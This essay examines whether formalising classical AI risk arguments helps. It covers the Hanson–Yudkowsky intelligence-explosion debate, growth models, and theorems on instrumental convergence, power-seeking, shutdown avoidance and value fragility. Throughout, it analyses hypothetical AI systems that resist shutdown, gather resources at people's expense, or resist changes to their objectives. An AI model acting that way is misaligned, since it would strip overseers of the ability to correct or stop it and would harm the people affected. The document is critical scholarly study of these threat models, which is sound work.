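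Ngo nevertheless thinks the theory is worth pursuing as a way to align neural networks that companies have built without it, much as Carnot's theory served Diesel. Others who know the mathematics well are less hopeful. In the comments on *What just happened*, an earlier post in the same series, a contributor whose result is the basis of a well-known paper in the field wrote that he saw little connection between this work and the AI systems now under development, and that he did it because it was extremely fun. Another commenter thought that intelligence is probably too complicated to have a theory like those in physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject that really is a mess looks the same to the people studying it as one that nobody has understood yet.

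## Does making the argument formal bring in false assumptions?

An equation for the growth of an unbuilt AI system needs numbers that nobody has measured, so the modeler usually takes them from something familiar, such as a human workforce. Defenders of the classical arguments object that this choice can determine the answer before any calculation. A model built from familiar parts tends to predict a world much like today's, and the equations make that prediction look better supported than it is.

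In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this going "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

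### Test near, apply far

Hanson attributed much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the abstractions each of them trusted. An abstraction keeps a few details of a thing and ignores the rest. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils, while someone deciding whether to hold it up in a lightning storm only needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Hanson analyzed sudden speedups in growth using abstractions from growth economics, which he said thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out on other cases. Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had largely worked out for himself, such as treating evolution, human thought and AI as ways of searching for solutions that differ in efficiency.

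Hanson's rule was that people should test new theories where evidence is plentiful, and apply to distant subjects only the ones that worked there, because new theories are very easy to invent. If someone proposed a new kind of matter to explain the voids between galaxies, he would want them to look for some of it closer to Earth. His forecast treated history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by sudden accelerations, the latest being farming and industry. If the pattern continued, the next acceleration would bring an economy that doubles every week to month, and he expected it to be worldwide instead of confined to one machine. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

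Asking for tested abstractions is different from asking for equations. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post, Hanson calls the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, but he exempts mathematics because its inferences are precise and reliable enough that dropping details does little harm. A paragraph of plain English that used well-tested concepts could pass his test, even though a differential equation built from new ones would fail. He suggests fairly ordinary tests, such as looking for examples and checking which claims hold for them, or applying two related abstractions to the same case and seeing whether they agree.

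Yudkowsky raised a good objection when he asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such observers would have had, and conceded that some might not have had enough to make a decent forecast. So Hanson's rule guards against bad new theories, but someone who follows it may fail to anticipate something that really is new.

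The other objection was that choosing a category can already amount to choosing a conclusion. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* Yudkowsky wrote that to use one word for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI is "very nearly to finish your thesis ...". He preferred to reason from causes. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it, but a chemist who knows what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle could predict it without ever having seen a poisoning. This example is hard to apply to AI because the chemist has seen many other molecules, and nobody in 2008 had comparable experience with the parts of a mind.

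### Agents as sealed boxes

In Hanson's formal model from 1998, computers do skilled human work and the economy doubles within months. Yudkowsky read it during the debate and complained that it left out minds faster than human ones and only made labor cheaper as computers got cheaper. He later described Hanson's analyses as full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", except that there were more of them and they cost less to build, teach and run.

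Yudkowsky's own argument was about making an artificial brain bigger, faster or better designed. He expected each of these changes to matter far more than adding workers. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because research builds on earlier results. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can. If he was right, a model that treats AI progress only as cheaper and more numerous workers leaves out most of what needs explaining.

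Hanson answered the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* He agreed that his models contained false assumptions, as does every model simple enough to solve. Physicists treat masses as points and surfaces as frictionless, and economists usually assume that people are identical, live forever and know everything. In each case, he wrote, the important question is "what neglected factors and false assumptions would most mislead us". The charge also amused him, because people usually complain that the agents in economic models are not human enough. He thought that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether their agents are humans or AIs. He added that modelers could include copying, backups, variable speeds or even a market in parts of minds if they had a reason to.

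Each assumption in a formal argument has to be checked separately. Hanson's list of simplifications includes the assumption that everybody perfectly enforces every deal. That probably does little harm in a model of wages. But if the question is whether AI systems would respect human property once they were strong enough to take it, assuming perfect enforcement assumes the answer. A commenter on Hanson's post made a similar point, objecting to how casually he carried human property rights over into a world of self-modifying AIs. Hanson's post says that economists drop the assumption when they have reason to, so the objection applies to a particular model used for a particular purpose, and an economist could repair that model.

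Something similar happened with thinking speed. Hanson explained that in the simplest models a single quantity of labor stands for the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that these do not scale alike, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson then accepted that a model could reasonably give researchers' speed its own effect. Yudkowsky could identify exactly which term was missing because Hanson had written the model down.

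Yudkowsky made the strongest version of his complaint five years later, in a footnote. Hanson had read a draft of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and pointed out that a modeler can leave out a factor without thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that in this case the omissions produced a "predictable directional bias". If modelers left things out at random, some omissions would make growth look too slow and others too fast. He thought bigger brains, faster brains and better designs all pushed growth up, and that Hanson had left them all out because they were hard to measure.

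But we can know that the bias runs one way only if we have listed all the omissions, and Hanson pointed to omitted factors that slow growth. At the start of the debate he described Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. In Hanson's view, they had the key insights but lacked the thousands of small ones that usually come from a large community of builders and users. A model of a lone AI improving itself may leave out the need for those small insights as easily as a growth model leaves out brain design.

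### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's reason for distrusting extrapolated trends has a respectable origin in economics. Economists had observed the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped restraining inflation in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation to continue, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas concluded that a regularity in past data may fail once a policy changes the behavior that produced it. To predict what a new policy will do, economists should model what people want and what constrains them, known as microfoundations, which ought to stay the same when the policy changes.

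Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of computing power kept to the same trend past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backward, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should produce a faster one. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would experience as much time in about 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing, so it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

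He had made the same argument in 2008, without Lucas's name, and had turned it into a formal model. Suppose that chip designers run as software on the chips they design, and that computers double in speed after every 18 months of the designers' own time. The first doubling takes 18 months. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months on an ordinary calendar, then 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. With speed rising smoothly instead of in steps, and with time in suitable units, the amount of time $y$ that the designers have experienced follows

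$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t),$$

which becomes infinite at the date $C$. An 18-month doubling time puts that date about 26 months away, so a choice between steps and a smooth curve, which hardly anyone would think to argue about, moves the explosion by ten months.

Moore's law could depend either on calendar time or on the time designers spend thinking. As long as all the designers are human, the data would look the same either way. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the designers think faster, which had never happened. Yudkowsky preferred the second hypothesis because of what he knew about how people design chips, and that seems a good reason. He added that the scenario was not going to happen and that he meant it only to illustrate strong feedback.

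Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky asked why it was less vetted than Hanson's own model, since both extended old ideas to a world nobody had seen. He also asked how many new assumptions a model can add before it no longer counts as vetted. Hanson said growth specialists were best placed to judge, which Yudkowsky regarded as an appeal to the authority of people who had only studied humans. They never agreed on a criterion, so preferring vetted abstractions is more useful as a forecaster's habit than as a way to settle disputes.

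Lucas wanted economists to replace one kind of model with another, so his critique doesn't support doing without a model. Nor does it guarantee that the replacement will be right. Microfoundations also have parameters, and for an unbuilt AI these may be harder to observe than the trend they explain.

### What an unknown exponent does

The growth equation from Sandberg's survey shows how much can depend on one such number. Put an AI system's capability $I$, starting at 1, in place of the stock of knowledge, call the exponent $r$, and set the pace at 0.1:

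$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.1\,I^{r}.$$

Three values of $r$ give these results:

| Exponent | $t = 1$ | $t = 5$ | $t = 10$ | $t = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.5$ | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| $r = 1$ | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.4 |
| $r = 1.5$ | 1.11 | 1.78 | 4 | infinite |

At $t = 1$ the three systems are practically identical, and at $t = 20$ one has quadrupled while another has gone to infinity. The reason is visible in the approximation for small $t$,

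$$I(t) \approx 1 + 0.1\,t + \tfrac{r}{2}(0.1\,t)^2.$$

The exponent appears only in the last term, which is tiny at first.

Real forecasters would be worse off than the table suggests, because they would also have to estimate the 0.1 from the same early data. If they adjust it separately for each exponent so that all three curves reach 1.65 at $t = 5$, the other two stay within 2 percent of the exponential curve until then. Ordinary errors in measuring capability would hide a difference that small. By $t = 20$ the three curves are at about 4.6, 7.4 and 75, and the third becomes infinite before $t = 23$.

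Setting $r$ to 1, because economic growth has been roughly exponential, rules out an explosion, while setting it to 1.5 guarantees one. Either modeler will have done the mathematics correctly and may present the result as a consequence of it, even though the choice of $r$ determined the result. This is the most convincing form of the defenders' objection.

The equation is also much smoother than anything Yudkowsky expected. He thought a slowly improving AI might take over many poorly defended computers, or suddenly understand AI theory well enough to redesign itself, and that the feedback would magnify each jump. On December 2, 2008, he wrote that for these reasons he did not believe in "any sort of math that will predict quantitatively the trajectory of a hard takeoff". This claim is narrower than saying that formal models are useless, and he published his model of the chip designers three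 days later.

He thought different problems called for different methods. People could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understood each part of the problem. To estimate how long a software project will take when it resembles a hundred others, they should look up how long the others took. For something really new, he thought, they can only imagine how the causes would work and draw loose conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. He would say that much faster engineers would speed up progress, but not that they would cut a doubling time in half.

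### Mathematics that does no work

Sometimes the added precision has no connection with the evidence at all. Yudkowsky's example in the debate was a theory of economic growth in which people get new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine them three at a time, $N$ ideas offer

$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

possible combinations. A hundred ideas offer 161,700 and a thousand offer about 166 million. The theorist then observes that nobody could explore so many, so growth depends on the number of people exploring. But this last step needs only the assumption that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Data that fit the theory support that assumption and tell nobody whether ideas really come from combining others in threes. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to build an AI on that principle would soon find out how little it explained.

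A definition can do more damage, because a valid proof may follow from it. Yudkowsky discusses a definition that Matt Mahoney advocated in 2010, under which an isolated program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would produce it) rises. This complexity can grow only very slowly. The original program and the number of steps are enough to describe an isolated, deterministic program after a billion steps, and the number adds roughly 30 bits. So the definition yields a proof that self-improvement can proceed no faster than the logarithm of time.

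The proof is correct, but it gives a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion only if a machine must become more complex in this sense before it can do anything important. That assumption is false. It came in with the definition, and it favored the skeptics. A program that rewrites itself to run a thousand times faster may become no more complex, and a program with an internet connection is not isolated.

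### What prose leaves out

Prose arguments depend on unmeasured quantities just as much as formal ones do, but readers have more trouble finding them. Yudkowsky's short version of his own case, "Smart minds build even smarter minds", is true in all three rows of the table, so people who agree with it may be assuming quite different values of $r$ without knowing it.

In 2008 he argued that a self-improving AI should either "flatline" or go foom. He thought it would improve at a pace humans could follow only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. The growth equation partly supports this, since only $r = 1$ gives steady exponential growth. But a system with $r = 0.5$ keeps growing, with ever longer doubling times, and reaches 36 times its starting capability at $t = 100$. A system with $r = 1.1$ does explode, but not until $t = 100$.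 At $t = 20$ it has reached 9.3 times its starting capability, compared with 6.2 for a system with $r = 0.9$. Over that period, growth looks much like ordinary compound interest for a fairly wide range of exponents.

Yudkowsky could reply that he had in mind a chain of equations feeding into one another, with jumps along the way. He could add that he was also arguing from history, since human brains of more or less constant design have produced roughly exponential progress, and progress should be faster when it also improves the brains. That may well be right, but it is a further claim about returns that doesn't follow from the image of a keyhole.

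Hanson criticized the same argument by imagining a company seeking investors. The company has studied many models of demand for its product, and nearly all fall into two groups. In one, demand grows slowly and the investors lose most of their million dollars. In the other, it grows fast and they make billions, so the company argues that the investment is worthwhile even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1 percent. Hanson thought investors should not be impressed, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, whatever share of the possible models predict fast growth. Finding models with explosive growth is weak evidence that such growth will happen. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, which shows that such growth is possible but not how often to expect it.

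### Yudkowsky's three steps

When Yudkowsky asked both sides for growth curves in 2013, he gave much the same reason that his critics did. He wrote that people who want a theory's consequences to follow without further argument have to write down its unstated workings, so that others can examine them. They may also discover that claims they found plausible have consequences they had overlooked. He set out a procedure for this in a section called "Three Steps Toward Formality".

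The first step is to write down those curves, one view at a time, with the historical facts that each side thinks rule out the alternatives. One view is that each equal gain in intelligence takes ten times as much effort as the one before, so self-improvement soon peters out. Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence against this view, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Hanson had already objected in 2008 that the small difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains fell far short of showing that natural selection escapes diminishing returns.

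The second step puts everyone's assumptions into a common format. The main result would be a large table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which observations people think count against them. Nobody has to decide yet who is right. The disagreement over hominid brains would become one entry in the table instead of a reason to dismiss the other side's entire case.

Investigators try to work out what to believe only in the third step. They assemble a range of models wide enough to include one close to the truth, give more weight to simpler and more regular models, adjust the weights in light of history, and calculate what the surviving models predict. Yudkowsky warned against looking for the single curve that fits best, since nobody knows exactly how hard it was for evolution to produce humans. In the growth example, an investigator would keep every value of $r$ that the early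 data allow and report how far apart the results are at $t = 20$.

This largely answers the objection about invented assumptions, because a modeler who does not know $r$ no longer has to pretend to. Somebody still has to decide how wide to make the range and how to weight its parts, and with so little data those choices can affect the forecast. A skeptic who starts with most of the weight on exponents below 1 will finish with a low probability of an explosion. But another reader can see that choice, change it and run the calculation again, and researchers can look for evidence about $r$, as some later did.

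Yudkowsky hoped only for yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions, and noted that macroeconomists have plenty of formal models but still disagree about what they show. He would trust a surprising result more if he could translate it back into simple language. He expected the answer to be that AI would go foom. He said that if a trustworthy-looking model showed otherwise, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it, though he would try not to hold it to a higher standard than a model he agreed with. He thought the full project would take at least a PhD thesis, and perhaps several well-funded researchers.

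## What happened when the classical arguments were turned into theorems?

Researchers have turned two of the classical arguments into theorems. Instrumental convergence has had the most attention, starting with a short workshop paper from MIRI in 2016, and a paper on value fragility followed a few years later. Most of the disputes since then have been over the bridging assumptions, which link the models to real AI systems, and over how much would follow about catastrophe even if those assumptions held.

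### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't care about

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable AI system would try to protect itself and gather resources, and Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. People disagreed about whether the thesis was obvious or absurd. Mark Waser thought that very intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation pays. The physicist Frank Tipler thought resources were so plentiful that such systems would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model in which they could check claims like these in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

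Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can choose. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and always finds the plan with the highest total score.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that needs some resources to carry out but eventually returns them and yields new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose people live in region $h$ and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Let $u$ be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from $h$, and suppose a cheap lunch in $h$ would provide the resources for a plan that scores $v > u$. Then every optimal plan takes resources from $h$, because a plan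 that takes nothing from $h$ could be carried out without $h$'s resources and so scores at most $u$.

The agent doesn't have to be completely indifferent. If $\Delta$ is the most that events in $h$ can change its score, the same conclusion holds whenever

$$v > u + \Delta.$$

With $u = 100$ and $v = 110$, an agent with $\Delta = 3$ always takes the resources. If $\Delta = 12$, the condition fails and the agent might leave $h$ alone.

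Anyone who expects AI systems to spare people can now say which term of the inequality they dispute. In this model the agent trades with the inhabitants of $h$ only while trading yields more than taking, so Waser has to assume that the machine is not much stronger than everybody else combined. Tipler's plentiful resources elsewhere don't help, because the agent can take those as well. Tipler would need to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square meter of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

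A large $\Delta$ isn't enough to protect the inhabitants either. In a toy version called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent likes 1s, and it can burn a bit for energy or spend energy to flip one. It burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. If it does care about the region, it sets almost every bit there to 1 or burns it. Inhabitants who wanted some other pattern don't get it in either case.

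Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that their theorems would look trivial to anyone who already believed Omohundro. Their agent is also more or less omniscient, which no real system can be, and like AIXI it is not part of the universe it acts on. A larger gap is that the theorems start from an agent whose goals are already fixed, so nobody can use them to work out how often AI systems would have a small $\Delta$.

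### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner, then starting a PhD at Oregon State University, wrote in *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* that he was surprised anyone had proved instrumental convergence, even in a toy model, and that the proof slightly raised his estimate of the risk from AI. He then looked for a result that would hold across goals. The best-known such result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021).

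The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more total reward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

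Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward an agent can collect from state $s$ onward if its reward function is $R$. Then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The expectation averages over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward the agent gets for being in its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

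A small case shows how this works. An agent can stop, which leaves it switched off forever, or continue and then settle permanently in one of three end states, A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward. Suppose the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The state where the agent picks among A, B and C has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them require the agent to continue, so the best policy continues with probability 3/4. (The two values of 3/4 match only because the rewards are uniform. With any other continuous distribution the probability would still be 3/4, but the POWER could differ.)

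The general theorem does not assume that rewards are random. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest number lands on "off" in 6 of them and on another state in 18. Whenever an assignment makes stopping best, swapping the rewards of "off" and A makes continuing best, so stopping cannot be best in more assignments than continuing is. Turner and colleagues prove that the same swap works in any environment where the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that the smaller set can be relabeled to fit inside the larger one, and where neither set can be reached by any other route. "Most" in their theorems always means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one.

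When the agent cares about average reward, a weaker condition is enough, and they conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid being shut down. In their Pac-Man example, going left runs into a ghost and leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible end states open. So most reward functions favor staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

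Optimal agents do not seek power by definition, though Turner himself had trouble with this point. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he softened an early claim because one of the links he had proved was "a bit tautological". The later paper settles the matter with a counterexample. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is twice as likely to be optimal, so for most goals in that environment the best choice is the one that leads to less POWER.

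### When training favors stopping

The 3/4 in the small case depends on treating the off state like the others. Suppose developers train the agent to accept being switched off, and this adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for "off". If the random part of that reward is $s$, continuing is best with probability $1-(s+b)^3$, as long as $s + b$ is below 1. Averaging over $s$ gives

$$P(\text{continue}) = \int_0^{1-b}\left[1-(s+b)^3\right]ds = \frac{3}{4} - b + \frac{b^4}{4}.$$

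A bonus of 0.25 makes the two choices about equally likely. With a bonus of 0.5 the best policy continues only 27 percent of the time, and with a bonus of 1 it always stops.

The theorem still holds in all of these cases. Continuing wins 18 of the 24 rearrangements whatever the bonus is, but training has made the other 6 much more likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others. They also mention that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking.

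Training can also favor avoiding shutdown. If the off state has a penalty of 0.5 instead of a bonus, the best policy continues 98 percent of the time. Developers could easily create such a penalty by accident, since a machine that is switched off finishes no work and so gets no reward. We therefore can't infer from the theorem, or from the designers' good intentions, whether trained systems will resist shutdown.

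In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They require only a decision procedure that people can redirect toward different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its utility function. This covers an agent that picks the best of a few random plans, and even one that looks for the worst outcome it can find. In the small case, an agent that chose one of the four end states at random would also continue with probability 3/4. The result therefore applies to more realistic systems, but its generality also shows that the conclusion depends on the number of outcomes on each side, not on the agent's intelligence.

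### Turner's second thoughts

While Turner was developing the theorems, Richard Ngo told him in an online discussion that it was misguided to think about optimal policies. Ngo argued that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated and take infinite computing power, so it might have little in common with what a trained system does. Turner answered that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him was a serious error, though he still thinks the theorems are relevant to agents that plan using an internal utility function.

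His other regret was that the theorems, like AIXI, describe agents that pursue their reward, which a trained network may not do. A revised version of the 2021 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, states in a footnote the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The footnote says this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward only for winning, and sometimes not.

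Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours of his own work into proving power-seeking theorems. He mainly criticizes a different counting argument, which holds that training will probably produce an AI that schemes against its developers because more possible goals would lead to scheming than not. His counterexample is a neural network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. An astronomical number of functions give the right answers on those 992 problems and nonsense on nearly all the others. Only a tiny share of functions add correctly, but the network learned to add. In a footnote, he says that two of his own papers also made irrelevant counting arguments.

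This is a good argument against treating a count as a probability, but it doesn't show that training favors safe goals, as several commenters pointed out. One compared Turner's position to hoping a rocket will reach the Moon because the equations of orbital mechanics contain errors. On this view, if a system would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, we shouldn't expect imperfect training to make it safe while leaving it just as capable. The comparison is a little unfair, because the addition network shows that departures from the count can be systematic and helpful. But another commenter asked about AI systems that developers train for a very long time to achieve outcomes in varied environments. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it. He had limited his essay to language models with only light training of that kind, and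 the commenters observed that developers were already training models more heavily.

### Wanting power and taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports a prediction of catastrophe. He had already criticized the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the newer paper, he distinguishes three claims that Bostrom conflates or omits in his statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that power would help with most goals, the second is that most intelligent agents will pursue power, and the third is that most will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about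 other people and the rule of law, which in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms means he has a large $\Delta$.

Turner and colleagues prove a result about which actions are optimal for most reward functions, but they say very little about the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, and write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They state in their conclusion that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. So Thorstad's complaint applies more to people who cite the paper as proof of danger than to the paper itself.

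His best example, Dreamland, replaces the single off state with a large network of states. The agent can never leave the network, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states where the agent can settle, and the outside world still has three, then the best policy enters Dreamland with probability 12/15, or 80 percent. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could solve the shutdown problem by giving their agents a Dreamland to enter. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between Dreamland and being switched off. In that case the number of states on each side can't be what matters, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown was based on that number.

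A reasonable reply is that hardly any goal would make someone care which sheep-counting state a machine is in, while many goals depend on what happens outside, so an agent with one of those goals would have a reason to stay out of Dreamland. But this reply relies on a claim about the goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorem had seemed to support its conclusion without one.

Other philosophers have tested how much still holds under more general assumptions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines choosing an agent's desires at random and asks which choices are then more likely to be rational. He finds a bias toward leaving less to chance. Given tea, coffee or a coin toss between the two, for example, an agent that prefers one drink does better to choose it than to toss the coin. He also finds biases toward keeping one's desires and keeping options open. But Thorstad reports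 that Gallow doubts disempowering people would keep options open, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to make deals with.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the convergence claim contains at least "an element of truth" but may have limited use for prediction, partly because people often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until they know what it wants. Ten million dollars is more useful than a seat in the Senate for some goals and less useful for others. In Turner's terms, the set of options that either one opens up doesn't contain a copy of the other's. Near-absolute power is easier to rank because it would help with nearly everything. Tarsney finds that convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of getting such power, a description that fits the superintelligence of the classical arguments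 much better than a system that people can still easily control.

Careful work has produced opposite answers on whether agents would protect their goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that a rational agent has no general reason to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it holds, because it no longer holds the one it dropped. Gallow found a bias towards keeping goals. The agents in the theorems would tend to keep theirs, because they judge every plan by their current goal, and a plan that includes abandoning that goal usually scores badly. Neither argument can establish whether real AI systems choose this way.

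In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it means to help, or promote, a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, the account needs a baseline for comparison. Acquiring a factory makes more paperclips likely compared with doing nothing, but perhaps not compared with hiring a good contractor. This question doesn't arise in the theorems because the agent compares all its plans and chooses the best.

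### Leaving something out of the objective

Value fragility has had a theorem since 2020. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world with $L$ attributes that people value, such as the quality and variety of what they read online. People always prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources rule out some combinations. A designer gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the proxy as far as it can without regard for the rest.

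If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could score higher by reducing that attribute a little more and using the freed resources to raise an included one. The lowest value might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome is terrible. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any level of human welfare, however low, optimizing the proxy will eventually push welfare below it, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so this is not guaranteed without the condition on the world.

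An example with two attributes shows why the loss can be so large. Let welfare be $x + y$, let the resource limit be $e^x + e^y \le 2$, and give the robot an objective that includes only $x$. The best outcome for people is $x = y = 0$. As the robot raises $x$, the limit allows these values:

| $x$ (in the objective) | $y$ (left out) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
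| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

In the last step, the robot gains 0.003 of $x$ and people lose about 3 of $y$. A person would have stopped long before, but the objective gives the robot no reason to.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a milder example, a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and quality and about 6.4 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 18.8. A system that maximizes only revenue and quality first raises the total to 20, which looks like success. It then continues until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 each and the others reach zero, for a total of 14.1. If the amounts can't go below zero, the total falls no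 further, and the result is worse than the starting point but far from catastrophic. Whether leaving out a small part of what people value can be disastrous, as the informal argument claims, therefore depends on how far the missing part can fall.

The theorem also depends on everything people value competing for the same resources. In the model, reducing any attribute always frees resources the robot can use. In reality, attributes sometimes support each other. If miserable users leave the site and take their ad revenue with them, a system that maximizes revenue has a reason to keep them from becoming too miserable. That would not protect people from a machine that no longer needed them, but the theorem does not establish when that would happen.

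The other crucial assumptions are that the robot never stops optimizing and that nobody changes its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this work to studies of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide once people optimize for it. It mentions a 2022 study in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models against an imperfect score and checked the results with a better one that stood in for human judgment. As optimization pressure increased, performance by the better score rose and then fell, as it does in the website example, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have ended up with a better model than they started with.

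Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that changing the assumptions can fix the problem. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, then any gain on its objective benefits people, but designers would need a way to protect attributes they never thought to list. People can also update the objective regularly so that it always includes whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the updates.

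That last requirement connects value fragility and instrumental convergence, which often seem like separate reasons for concern in the classical case. In this model, an incomplete objective does lasting damage only if nobody corrects it in time, so someone who expects catastrophe needs to explain why people would fail to correct it. Instrumental convergence would be one explanation, if it leads the robot to resist having its objective changed. Anyone who doubts that AI systems will protect their goals therefore has reason to worry less about value fragility too, unless the damage comes too quickly for people to respond.

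### Hidden premises and new ones

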